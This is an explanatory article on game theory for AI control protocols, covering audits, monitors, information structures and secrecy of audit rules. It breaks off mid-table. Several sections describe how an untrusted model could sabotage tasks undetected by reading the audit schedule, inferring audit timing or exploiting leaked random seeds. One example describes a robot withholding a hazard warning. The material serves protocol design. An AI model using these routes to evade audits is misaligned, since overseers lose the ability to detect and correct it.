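# How information structure assumptions change guarantees in AI control protocols

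## What is an information structure, and what does a guarantee depend on?

A control protocol is a fixed arrangement of monitoring, auditing and restriction around an AI model, meant to limit harm even if the model tries to cause it. Its designers state how safe it is in the worst case, because a model trying to cause harm would look for any gap in the protocol. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes control more broadly, as monitoring a running system and intervening in it, including when the system may try to undermine those efforts. The overseer consists of the people and trusted tools that monitor the model. The model is called "untrusted" because those who assess its safety do not assume it has good intentions, whether or not they have found evidence of bad ones.

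A worst-case claim about such an arrangement is a claim about a game in the mathematical sense. In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) say that a formal description of a game must include the players, their preferences, their information, the actions available to them, and how all of these influence the outcome. An information structure specifies the players' information in full: what each side observes, when it observes it, and what it knows about the other's observations. Changing only the information structure can greatly change the result the overseer can count on. In the example below, with three tasks and one audit, that result falls from 0, the same as with an honest model, to −1, the same as with no audit.

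Much of the relevant theory comes from the study of inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s, in which an inspector who can make only a few visits faces a party that may want to hide a violation. An overseer who can audit only a few of a model's many tasks is in much the same position as the inspector.

### The basic terms

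A *player* is anyone who makes decisions in the game. One of Turocy and von Stengel's examples has two players, a software vendor who may inspect and a customer who has agreed to a licence and may cheat on it.

A *strategy* is a plan that gives a choice for every situation in which the player might have to choose. The vendor's strategies are short ("inspect", "don't inspect") because the vendor chooses once and sees nothing beforehand. A player who sees something first has longer strategies, such as "buy if the provider offers high quality, refuse if it offers low". This counts as a single strategy, although the player will use only half of it.

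A *payoff* is a number for how much a player likes an outcome. In the licence game, both sides get 0 if the customer complies and the vendor does not inspect. If the customer cheats undetected, the customer gets 10 and the vendor gets −10. If the vendor inspects an honest customer, the vendor gets −1 and the customer gets 0. If the vendor inspects a cheating customer, the customer gets −90 and the vendor gets −6, because of the hassle. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs. An expected payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

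A player using a *mixed strategy* picks an action at random, with set probabilities. Suppose the vendor inspects one time in ten. Cheating then brings the customer 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0 on average, the same as complying. If the vendor inspects more often than that, the customer loses on average by cheating. So the vendor can deter cheating without inspecting every customer.

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. The licence game is not zero-sum, because inspecting an honest customer leaves the vendor worse off and the customer no better off. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the expected result when both sides play as well as possible. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0 because a player who throws each sign a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone.

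Game theorists use *information sets* to record what each player knows when making a decision. They draw the game as a tree with a branching point for each decision, then group the points that a player cannot tell apart. Each group is an information set, and the player has to make the same choice throughout it. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a startup whose large rival announces a competing product. Half the time the rival has the basis for a strong product, and otherwise the announcement is a bluff. Against a strong rival the startup does better to sell out (a payoff of 4 rather than −4, in millions of dollars), and against a bluffer it does better to stay in the market (20 rather than 4). The announcement looks the same either way, so both positions lie in one information set and the startup has to make the same choice in both. If someone tells the startup the truth, the set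 splits in two. The moves and payoffs stay the same, but this is a different game with different best strategies.

### The minimax theorem and the guarantee

Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the overseer's expected payoff when the overseer uses mixed strategy *x* and the model uses mixed strategy *y*. Two quantities matter:

- max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ]
- min over *y* of [ max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ]

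The max-min is the overseer's payoff when it picks the strategy that does best against the model's most damaging reply. The min-max is the overseer's payoff when the model commits first, picking the strategy against which the overseer's best reply earns the least. The max-min can never exceed the min-max, because in the min-max the overseer replies to a known strategy.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies on each side, the two quantities are equal as long as both players may randomise. That is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. (With infinitely many strategies the equality can fail. The games here are small enough for this not to arise.)

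The overseer's *guarantee* is the max-min, the best expected result it can secure whatever the model does. Because this is an average, an overseer with a guarantee of −1/3 might get either +1 or −1 in each run. The guarantee doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do because, as Turocy and von Stengel note, the worst case covers all the opponent's possible strategies, rational or not.

The theorem also gives a way to prove that a guarantee is the best possible. If the overseer has a strategy that secures at least *v* whatever the model does, and the model has a strategy that holds the overseer to at most *v* whatever the overseer does, then *v* is the value. No protocol can guarantee more under the same rules.

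The maximum and minimum in these formulas range over the players' strategies. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player can tell apart, so the information sets determine which strategies are available. The overseer can plan to audit whichever task looks sabotaged only if it can see sabotage, and the model can plan to sabotage a task that the overseer will not audit only if it knows which tasks those are. A guarantee without a stated information structure therefore has no definite meaning, because the strategies its worst case covers are unspecified.

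### Four questions

Writing out an information structure means answering four questions about each side:

1. What does it observe?
2. When does it observe it?
3. What does it know about the other side's observations?
4. May it change its plan in response?

Modelers often leave the answers unstated. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, survey decades of models, many of them made for nuclear safeguards, and complain that many document their assumptions so poorly that practitioners can hardly tell whether a model fits their own inspections. As part of a remedy, they sort the models by who may adapt. A plant operator may set the date of a violation at the start of the year or decide during the year, and the inspector may schedule visits in either way, which gives four combinations. What the operator can see also matters, because an operator who sees an inspector on site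 can time a violation around the visit, whereas a remote instrument may record unnoticed.

The difference is large enough to matter in practice. Suppose an inspector makes one inspection at some point during the year and a thorough one at the end that finds everything, and an operator wants a violation to go undetected for as long as possible. If the operator must fix the starting date in advance, the expected time to detection when both sides play optimally is 1/*e* of the year, about 134 days. If the operator can wait to see when the inspector comes, it is half the year, about 183 days. The inspector has the same number of visits and the same instruments in both cases, so the increase comes only from the operator's ability to react.

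Each side's knowledge of what the other observes is the easiest of these to overlook. Game theorists often assume that the structure of a game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This may be reasonable for an inspectorate and a state that has signed a treaty, because the treaty can specify the number of visits. It is a much stronger assumption for an AI model working inside a company's computer systems, where the overseer may believe that a log is private when the model can in fact read it.

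### Three tasks and one audit

A model does three tasks in order and may sabotage at most one. The overseer can audit one task, and an audit always detects sabotage in the task it covers. The overseer gets +1 for catching sabotage, −1 for missing it and 0 if there was none. The model gets the opposite. This is a small case of a game that Melvin Dresher published in 1962 with verifying a nuclear test ban in mind. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) later generalised the game.

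Suppose first that neither side observes anything about the other's choice. Each simply picks a task, or in the model's case possibly none, and the overseer's payoffs are these:

| | Sabotage task 1 | Sabotage task 2 | Sabotage task 3 | No sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit task 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Audit task 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Audit task 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the overseer audits each task with probability 1/3, its expected payoff when the model sabotages a task is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3. If the model sabotages nothing, the payoff is 0, so the overseer can guarantee at least −1/3. If the model instead sabotages one task chosen uniformly at random, the overseer audits the sabotaged task with probability 1/3 whichever task it picks, and its expected payoff is again −1/3. The overseer therefore can't guarantee more than −1/3, which is the value of the game.

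Uneven audit probabilities would lower the overseer's payoff. If task *i* is audited with probability *p*, sabotaging it gives the overseer an expected payoff of 2*p* − 1, so the model will sabotage the task with the smallest *p*. The three probabilities add up to 1, so if they are uneven, the smallest is below 1/3.

With a perfect monitor, the overseer sees whether the model has sabotaged a task before deciding whether to audit it. The overseer can then save the audit for a task where the monitor shows sabotage. Under this plan, the overseer gets +1 if the model sabotages any task and 0 if it abstains, so the plan guarantees at least 0. The model can hold the overseer to 0 by doing honest work, so the value of the game is 0. If the model plays well, the overseer never uses the audit. The overseer could also announce this plan beforehand without losing anything.

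If we remove the monitor and let the model see the audit schedule before it starts, the model knows which task the overseer will audit, even if the overseer draws that task at random. The model sabotages one of the two unaudited tasks, so the overseer always gets −1. Since no outcome is worse than −1, that is the value.

The model gains here because it sees the outcome of the draw. Knowing only the odds, one third for each task, would not help it, because the calculation of −1/3 already includes the model's best reply to those odds. Randomising protects the overseer as long as the outcome stays hidden until the model has acted.

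The payoff table also gives the values 0 and −1. Without randomisation, the max-min is −1, because every row contains a −1, and the min-max is 0, because the model's safest column is the one without sabotage. The result is therefore −1 if the model sees the overseer's choice before making its own, and 0 if the overseer sees the model's choice first. When both players can randomise and neither sees the other's choice, the max-min and min-max both equal −1/3.

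Suppose the model can't see the audit schedule but learns after each task whether the overseer audited it. This leaks less than a visible schedule, but the model can still wait until the overseer has used its audit, then sabotage any remaining task without being caught. Von Stengel's formula gives this game a value of −1/2.

| What the overseer sees before using the audit | What the model sees | Overseer's guarantee |
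|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has sabotaged the task | Makes no difference | 0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | −1/3 |
| Nothing | After each task, whether the overseer audited it | −1/2 |
| Nothing | The audit schedule, in advance | −1 |

### What zero-sum payoffs leave out

Nobody can say with confidence what goals an untrusted model would have, if any. Setting its payoff to the exact opposite of the overseer's avoids having to guess. The overseer's max-min strategy secures the guarantee against every strategy on the model's list, including the one it would choose under a different goal. Turocy and von Stengel describe the same device in computer science, where analysts treat the environment as an opponent that picks the worst possible order of events. The assumption does not imply malice, and Avenhaus and Krieger include a model of equipment inspection that treats machinery as if it would fail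 in the most damaging way. They also quote Grümm, who in 1983 defended the assumption of cheating in nuclear safeguards by comparing it to airport control, which has to assume any handbag could contain prohibited goods, without suspecting any particular passenger.

The max-min guarantee is pessimistic, and the licence game gives an idea of how much. The vendor's max-min strategy is to inspect every time, which secures −6. That worst case occurs when the customer cheats despite certain inspection and loses 90 as a result. If both sides instead play best responses to each other, the vendor averages −2. The two figures would be equal in a zero-sum game. They can differ when interests are only partly opposed, and extra information can then have effects that a zero-sum analysis rules out.

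In real oversight, the interests of the overseer and the model are only partly opposed. The three-task game's scoring is a little odd because an overseer who gets +1 for caught sabotage and 0 for no sabotage would prefer a clumsy saboteur to an honest model. Avenhaus and Krieger use a more plausible ranking for an inspector, in which lawful behaviour with no alarm is best, followed by a false alarm, a detected violation and an undetected violation. Von Stengel leaves the score for a catch adjustable, and changing it changes the guarantee. If catching sabotage is worth 0 rather than +1, the same blind audit guarantees only 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (−1) = −2/3. Guarantees under different information structures are therefore comparable only when the scoring is the same.

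Using the audit also lowers the overseer's payoff by an amount *c* that the model does not gain, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In the game where neither side observes anything, the guarantee drops to −1/3 − *c*, and once *c* exceeds 2/3 the overseer does better by never auditing and accepting −1. The guarantee still makes sense, because the max-min uses only the overseer's own payoffs, but the overseer can no longer assume that the model's best play for itself is also the play that hurts the overseer most. False alarms similarly break the zero-sum assumption because, as Avenhaus and Krieger point out, they lower both sides' payoffs.

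The table's biggest omission is the benefit of the work itself. An overseer who never lets the model do any tasks gets 0 under every information structure, and no guarantee in the table beats that, so the table alone favors leaving the model switched off. Suppose instead that each task brings a benefit *w*, with the harm from sabotage already counted in the −1. Running the model then guarantees the overseer 3*w* plus the value of the game. This breaks even at *w* = 1/9 if neither side observes anything, at 1/6 if the model learns about audits as they happen, and at 1/3 if the model can read the schedule. An overseer who wrongly assumed the schedule was secret would require only a third of the benefit needed to justify the risk.

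## Does knowing more always help?

In the three-task game, the overseer's guarantee rises when the overseer sees more and falls when the model sees more. The same is true of every zero-sum game. When the two sides share some interests, though, learning something can leave a player worse off. Both claims need a definition of "seeing more", and the standard one comes from the study of a single decision maker.

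### Comparing two monitors

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to block work that may contain sabotage. Suppose also, for now, that the sabotage is like a fault in a machine rather than a choice by someone who anticipates the overseer. A monitor either flags the work or does not. Its hit rate is the probability of a flag if the work contains sabotage, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of a flag if the work is honest.

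An overseer who knows how bad each mistake is and how often sabotage occurs can calculate which of two monitors gives the lower expected loss. The statistician David Blackwell wanted a comparison that would hold for every decision, whatever the losses. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Signal A is *more informative* than signal B if every combination of expected losses that a decision maker can achieve with B is also achievable with A.

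The theorem ties this to garbling, which means adding noise to a signal in a way that does not depend on the truth. Write *W*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a monitor shows *y* when the truth is *x*. A second monitor *W*′ is a garbling of *W* if there are probabilities *K*(*y*′ | *y*) such that

*W*′(*y*′ | *x*) = Σ over *y* of *K*(*y*′ | *y*) × *W*(*y* | *x*).

The truth *x* does not appear in *K*, so someone who sees only the first monitor's output could randomly generate the second monitor's output from it. Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as good as a second for every decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

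If adding noise to one signal can produce another, the first is at least as useful for any decision, because whoever has it can add the noise privately and act as they would have on the second. The converse, that a signal at least as useful for every decision can be turned into the other by adding noise, is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for cases with two possible truths and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) generalises the theorem and describes it as two representations of the same ordering of signals, one based on how useful they are and the other on whether adding noise to one could produce the other.

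The 1951 paper also shows that judging signals by their worst-case loss in every decision problem gives the same ranking as judging them by average loss, so an overseer who cares about guarantees can use the same ranking.

The table compares three monitors when one piece of work in ten contains sabotage. Blocking honest work counts as a loss of 1. The last two columns give the overseer's lowest average loss per piece of work when letting sabotage through counts as a loss of 10 and when it counts as a loss of 3.

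| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.195 |

Monitor A's entry in the first cost column is 0.38, the sum of 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 for misses and 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 for false alarms. With monitor B and the lower miss cost of 3, the overseer does best to ignore the flags and block nothing, for a cost of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

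Monitor B is a garbling of monitor A, because randomly keeping 70% of A's flags and flagging 20% of the work A left unflagged reproduces B's error rates. The hit rate becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. No overseer has a reason to prefer B, however it weighs misses against false alarms.

A and C can't be ranked in this way, because A is better when the loss from a miss is 10 and C is better when it is 3, with the switch at 4.5. *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (Goela and Raginsky, 2018) gives a geometric test for communication channels that also applies to monitors. The test plots every pair of false-alarm and hit rates that a user of the monitor can reach, including by responding to flags at random. With two possible truths, one monitor dominates another exactly when its region contains the other's.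 Neither A's region nor C's contains the other. The overseer could lower A's false-alarm rate to 0.05 only by acting on a random quarter of its flags, which would leave a hit rate of 0.2, against C's 0.5. Raising C's false-alarm rate to 0.2 would mean blocking some unflagged work at random, which would give a hit rate of about 0.58, against A's 0.8.

No single number can settle such cases, because it would rank every pair of signals and so must sometimes rank the less useful one higher. For example, a flag or its absence reveals on average about 0.105 bits about the truth with A and 0.095 with C, yet C is the better monitor when the loss from a miss is 3. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Radner and Stiglitz rejected single-number measures on these grounds.

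### Zero-sum games

If the model chooses whether to sabotage and knows what monitor the overseer has, giving the overseer a new signal cannot lower the guarantee. The signal adds to the overseer's strategies without removing any, since the overseer can still ignore it and act as before.

This argument holds whether or not the model is aware of the signal, because the worst case already includes the responses of a model with full information about the monitor. In a zero-sum game, the model's best play can keep the overseer from getting more than the value of the game, but it cannot push an overseer who plays optimally below that value. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that giving the model extra information cannot raise the overseer's guarantee.

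This assumes that nothing else about the game changes. If installing the monitor also gives the model new information, or if the signal gets worse once the overseer acts on it, the comparison is between different games.

The three-task game shows how much even a poor monitor can help. After the model finishes all three tasks, a monitor checks each one separately, with a hit rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The overseer reads the results before assigning its audit. A flag is twice as likely on a sabotaged task as on an honest one, so the overseer audits a flagged task, choosing at random if there are several. If there are no flags, it picks a task at random.

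Suppose the model sabotages a task. There are two ways for the overseer to catch it:

- The monitor flags the sabotaged task, with probability 0.4. The other two tasks have no flags with probability 0.64, one flag with probability 0.32 and two flags with probability 0.04. The overseer then audits the right task with probability 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, which averages 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.013 = 0.813. This route contributes 0.4 × 0.813 = 0.325.
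- The monitor misses the sabotaged task, with probability 0.6. The overseer now catches the sabotage only if neither honest task has a flag and its random choice happens to be right. This route contributes 0.6 × 0.64 × 1/3 = 0.128.

Together these give a detection probability of 0.453, up from 0.333 without the monitor. The overseer's expected payoff is 0.453 − 0.547 = −0.093, up from −0.333. This is the value of the game, because the model can hold the overseer to it by choosing the task to sabotage uniformly at random. A flagged task is then the most likely to be the sabotaged one, so no audit rule does better than auditing a flagged task. A monitor that misses 60% of sabotage therefore closes more than two thirds of the gap between a blind audit and a perfect monitor.

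For a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f* no higher than *h*, the detection probability simplifies to [(1 − *f*)² + *h*(2 − *f*)] / 3. If the two rates are equal, the flags carry no information and the probability is 1/3. Garbling the monitor by deleting half its flags at random lowers the hit rate to 0.2 and the false-alarm rate to 0.1. The value then drops to −0.207, which is still better than having no monitor.

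By the same formula, extra information stops helping once detection reaches 1/2, which happens at a hit rate of about 0.48 when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 0.2. Beyond that point the model does better by working honestly than by sabotaging, so the value stays at 0 even with a perfect monitor. The value levels off because a catch is scored as +1. If a catch is scored as 0 instead, the noisy monitor raises the guarantee from −0.667 to −0.547, and each further improvement to the monitor raises it more.

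### When both sides' information changes

In practice, changes to a protocol often affect what both sides know. A new logging system may give the overseer a clearer view of the model's work, but the model may also be able to read the logs. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found the exact condition under which one information structure is at least as good as another for a given player in every zero-sum game.

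Call the structures *u* and *v*. The overseer does at least as well under *u* in every game exactly when there is a way to garble the overseer's information in *u*, and a way to garble the model's information in *v*, that makes the two structures identical. Sufficiency takes one line, as Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, help to make clear with their notation:

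value(*u*) ≥ value(*u* with the overseer's signal garbled) = value(*v* with the model's signal garbled) ≥ value(*v*).

The first inequality holds because the overseer lost information, and the last because the model did. If no such garblings exist, some zero-sum game gives the overseer a higher value under *v*. Gensbittel and his co-authors also turn the ordering into a numerical distance, which bounds how much a change of information structure can affect the value.

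The condition is simpler when the two sides' signals are independent once the truth is known. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) state this simpler condition in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, and extend the theorem to continuous signals, such as a suspicion score. For *u* to be better for the overseer in every game, the overseer's signal in *v* must be a garbling of its signal in *u*, and the model's signal in *u* must be a garbling of its signal in *v*. The shared log fails this test if the model learns anything new from it. The log may still be worth having, but the designer has to work that out for the particular game.

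Pęski's theorem concerns signals about a fact that neither side chose, such as whether some existing code has a flaw, but the monitor in the three-task game reports on the model's own move. More information still can't hurt the overseer in that game, because it can always ignore or garble what it sees. However, the theorem's "exactly when" does not automatically extend to this case.

De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg, in *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, show that functions measuring the value of information in these games have two properties. The first is monotonicity in Blackwell's sense, which means that each player gains from knowing more, so a guarantee rises with one side's information and falls with the other's. The second is concavity on the space of conditional probabilities, which means that the function's value at the average of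 two points is at least the average of its values at those points. They also prove that any function with both properties is the value function of some zero-sum game, so any general law about these value functions must follow from these two properties.

A second monitor can help more than the first, so the returns from added information don't always diminish. Suppose two monitors each show a random-looking bit, and the bits match if the work is honest and differ if it contains sabotage. Either bit alone reveals nothing about whether the work is honest, but comparing the two always reveals it. A designer who expects a second monitor to add less than the first therefore needs a reason specific to the case.

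Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some small change to a signal gives a player more information but a lower payoff. They measure information by a single number and allow any change that raises it. Such a change need not be an improvement in Blackwell's sense, as with monitors A and C, so their result is consistent with the earlier ones. An overseer who keeps the old signal and adds to it can still rely on "more information cannot hurt", but one who replaces a monitor with another that scores higher on some benchmark cannot.

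### When interests are not opposed

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses the colour aloud, and then the other guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets 2, whether or not they are right. If they guess different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets 0.

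When neither player has seen the card, the second player does best by guessing the opposite colour to the first, which gives an average payoff of 3, compared with 2 for copying. The first player also averages 3. If the first player sees the card and the second player knows this, the first names the true colour and the second copies. Each then gets 2, so the first player gets 1 less than without seeing the card.

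An overseer in a zero-sum game could ignore the card, but the first player here can't credibly promise to do so. If the second player expected a random guess, they would guess the opposite colour, and the first player could then collect 6 every time by naming the card's true colour. The second player therefore copies the first player's guess.

The loss comes from the second player knowing that the first has seen the card. If the first player looked at the card in secret, the second player would still guess the opposite colour and the first player would get 6. If the second player thinks there is a probability *r* that the first has seen the card, copying gives the second player 2 and guessing the opposite gives 3(1 − *r*) on average, so the second player copies once *r* exceeds 1/3.

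| Second player's belief | First player has seen the card | First player has not |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1/3 | 6 | 3 |
| *r* above 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

In each row, the player who has seen the card does at least as well as the one who has not. Moving down a row is what causes harm, and it also harms an uninformed player if the other side suspects them of looking. This fits *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991), which argues that the classic examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game, where a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information becomes finer.

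Bertschinger and colleagues describe the same effect in a market with two producers. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing, the firm that moves first makes 6 units and earns 18, and the observer's best response is to make 3, which earns 9. The observer would like to commit to making 4 regardless, but once the rival has made 6, making 4 would earn less than making 3.

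An overseer's own extra information cannot lower its max-min guarantee in any game, because the overseer can ignore the information, whatever the opponent's payoffs are. In the card game, the first player's max-min is 2 whether or not it sees the card, because a second player who always copies holds it to 2 either way. Extra information can still lower the result the overseer should expect if the model pursues its own goals. Someone who justifies a protocol by predicting the model's behaviour, rather than by the worst case, therefore has to check whether the model would behave worse if it knew about a new monitor.

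Bassan and colleagues identify a class of games where more information helps everyone. In these games, one payoff profile under the richer information is best for all players at once. That profile is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. A lone decision maker always meets this condition, as does a team whose members all receive the same payoff, so Blackwell's single-agent setting is a special case. The card game does not meet it, because one player's best outcome gives that player 6 and the other 0.

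The condition is necessary only in a limited sense. For any set of feasible payoffs without a single best profile, the paper constructs a game with that set in which a player prefers an equilibrium under less information. In other games with the same feasible payoffs, every player may still benefit from knowing more.

### A shared goal and private knowledge

Some research on AI oversight assumes that the AI's and the human's interests largely coincide. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that either acts on its own or asks for oversight at each step, while a human decides whether to trust or oversee it. The human can override the agent only if the agent asks. Neither side has private information. Under conditions that tie the two sides' payoffs together and penalize the agent for asking, an increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human.

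*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same choices and adds private information on both sides. The human and the AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows how much each outcome matters, and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is. Tong makes the game tractable by assuming that actions in one round have no physical effect on the next.

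The main example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator on the floor cannot. The grasp is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The operator puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so they expect 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grasp.

Suppose the robot knows the bracket is failing, and asking for oversight lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator does not treat the request as evidence, the grasp still looks worth 49 and the operator lets it go ahead. The robot anticipates this, so it does not ask, and the load will probably fall. If both sides instead understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, the operator stops the grasp, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. The operator's expected payoff rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 ×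 100 = 271. Tong's figure for the team's gain is smaller, 96, because the robot sees only a 50% chance that this operator would want the grasp stopped.

The failure occurs when the hazard is fairly unlikely, with a probability below about 0.34. The operator's reasonable trust in the robot then blocks the warning. Tong calls this region a "slab" of avoidable harm. At higher probabilities, the operator would oversee anyway. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents, or the robot can accept a loss to ask before the operator is ready to respond, so that the operator takes later requests seriously.

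This is consistent with the result of Bassan and colleagues. Shared rewards make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they do not ensure that the players reach it. Here, the robot's knowledge does not help because its request has no agreed meaning. The remedy also depends on the shared reward. A robot rewarded for letting the load fall would never make the request, and under these rules the operator could not intervene without it.

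## Should the overseer's rule be secret?

An overseer who audits at random can hide the rule, such as "audit each task with probability 1/3", the random draw, such as "audit task 2 today", or both. A company that calls its audit policy confidential may mean either. The overseer must hide the draw in the three-task game. Hiding the rule does not improve the guarantee, and it can make the result worse in games that are not zero-sum.

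### The rule and the draw

In a zero-sum game, the overseer can publish an optimal rule without weakening its guarantee, because the guarantee already assumes the model's most damaging reply. Keeping the rule secret would not improve the guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the model has a strategy that limits the overseer to at most the value of the game, and it can compute that strategy from the payoffs without seeing the rule.

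Secrecy can help an overseer whose rule is flawed. Suppose the overseer audits three tasks with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the model knows these probabilities, it sabotages task 2 or 3, and the overseer gets 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2. If the probabilities are secret, the model might choose a task uniformly at random, which gives −1/3. The overseer's guarantee is still −1/2, though, because the model might pick task 2 anyway.

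Leaking the draw lowers the overseer's guarantee from −1/3 to −1, and a partial leak lowers it by less. Suppose the model gets a hint that names the audited task with probability *q* and each of the other two with probability (1 − *q*)/2. If *q* is at least 1/3, the model does best to sabotage a task the hint did not name. The audit then catches the sabotage with probability (1 − *q*)/2, so the overseer gets 2 × (1 − *q*)/2 − 1 = −*q*. A hint that is right half the time therefore lowers the guarantee to −1/2.

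*Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) studies this kind of leak in general. One player announces a mixed strategy and draws an action from it, and the other sees the announcement and a noisy signal of the action. Athanasakos and Perlaza proved that the result always lies between the game's value when the action is hidden and its value when the action is fully visible. In one of their examples, the announcing player's expected loss is about 0.22 when the action is hidden and rises to 2 as the noise disappears. In another, the best strategy is not random, so the announcement already reveals the action and the signal makes no difference.

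In practice, the distinction depends on how the overseer generates its random numbers. If a program picks the audits from a seed that the model can read, publishing the program lets the model predict every audit.

### When publication helps

The case for publishing the rule is stronger when the overseer's and the model's interests are only partly opposed. An example is a single task that the overseer may audit and the model may sabotage. Each cell gives the overseer's payoff and then the model's.

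| | Model is honest | Model sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | −0.1, 0 | −0.2, −1 |
| Overseer does not audit | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |

The overseer loses a little by auditing honest work and a lot by missing sabotage. The model gains if its sabotage succeeds and loses if the overseer catches it.

Suppose neither side sees the other's choice or strategy. If the overseer audits with probability *p*, the model's expected payoff from sabotage is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, which equals the honesty payoff of 0 when *p* = 1/2. If the model sabotages with probability *s*, the overseer's expected payoff is −0.1 − 0.1*s* from auditing and −*s* from not auditing. These are equal when *s* = 1/9. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize at these rates, and the overseer's expected payoff is −1/9, or about −0.111.

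If the overseer instead announces an audit rate just above 1/2 and sticks to it, sabotage has a negative expected payoff for the model, so the model works honestly. The overseer's only loss comes from auditing, which gives it an expected payoff of about −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05. The audit rate has hardly changed and the model's expected payoff is still 0, but the overseer's loss has more than halved because the model no longer sabotages one task in nine.

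The overseer can't get this result by planning the same rate in private. Once the model is sure to be honest, every audit wastes 0.1, so the overseer would rather not audit. The model can predict this and would start to sabotage again. Publishing the rate helps only if the overseer also commits to it, meaning that it binds itself to the rate before the model chooses. Games where one player commits and the other responds are called Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm sets its output first.

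Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, applied this idea to inspections by letting the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspected party has already promised to do its duty, so it can't respond by openly threatening to break its word. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore consider leadership a natural fit for inspectors, who can credibly announce a plan and follow it. The advantage of leading carries over to games with several periods, where the inspected party behaves legally for as long as inspections remain.

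von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a general result for finite two-player games. A player who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, meaning any pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. The leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a trusted go-between gives each player private advice that the player has no reason to ignore. The comparison with Nash equilibria is easy to see, because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy. The follower may then be indifferent between several replies, as the model is at an audit rate of exactly 1/2, but a slight change in the leader's strategy usually settles the matter in the leader's favour.

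The result of −0.05 is a prediction about a model with particular payoffs, not a guarantee in the sense used so far. A model that sabotages regardless of consequences would leave the overseer with 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. The overseer's max-min strategy is to audit every time, which guarantees −0.2.

| What the model sees | Overseer's best audit rate | Result if the model has the payoffs above | Result if the model always sabotages |
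|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the rule nor the draw | 1/2 | −0.111 | −0.6 |
| The rule | Just above 1/2 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| The rule and the draw | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The bottom row shows that even full disclosure can beat full secrecy. If the model sees the draw, the overseer has to audit every time to deter it, but its loss is only 0.1. An overseer who is unsure about the model's goals has to weigh the two right-hand columns. With these numbers, it should audit everything if it thinks the chance that the model can't be deterred is above 1/9.

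### When the same rule works either way

An overseer may not know whether the model has seen the rule. This can matter a great deal. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give an example in which one player chooses between *a* and *b* and the other between *c* and *d*:

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
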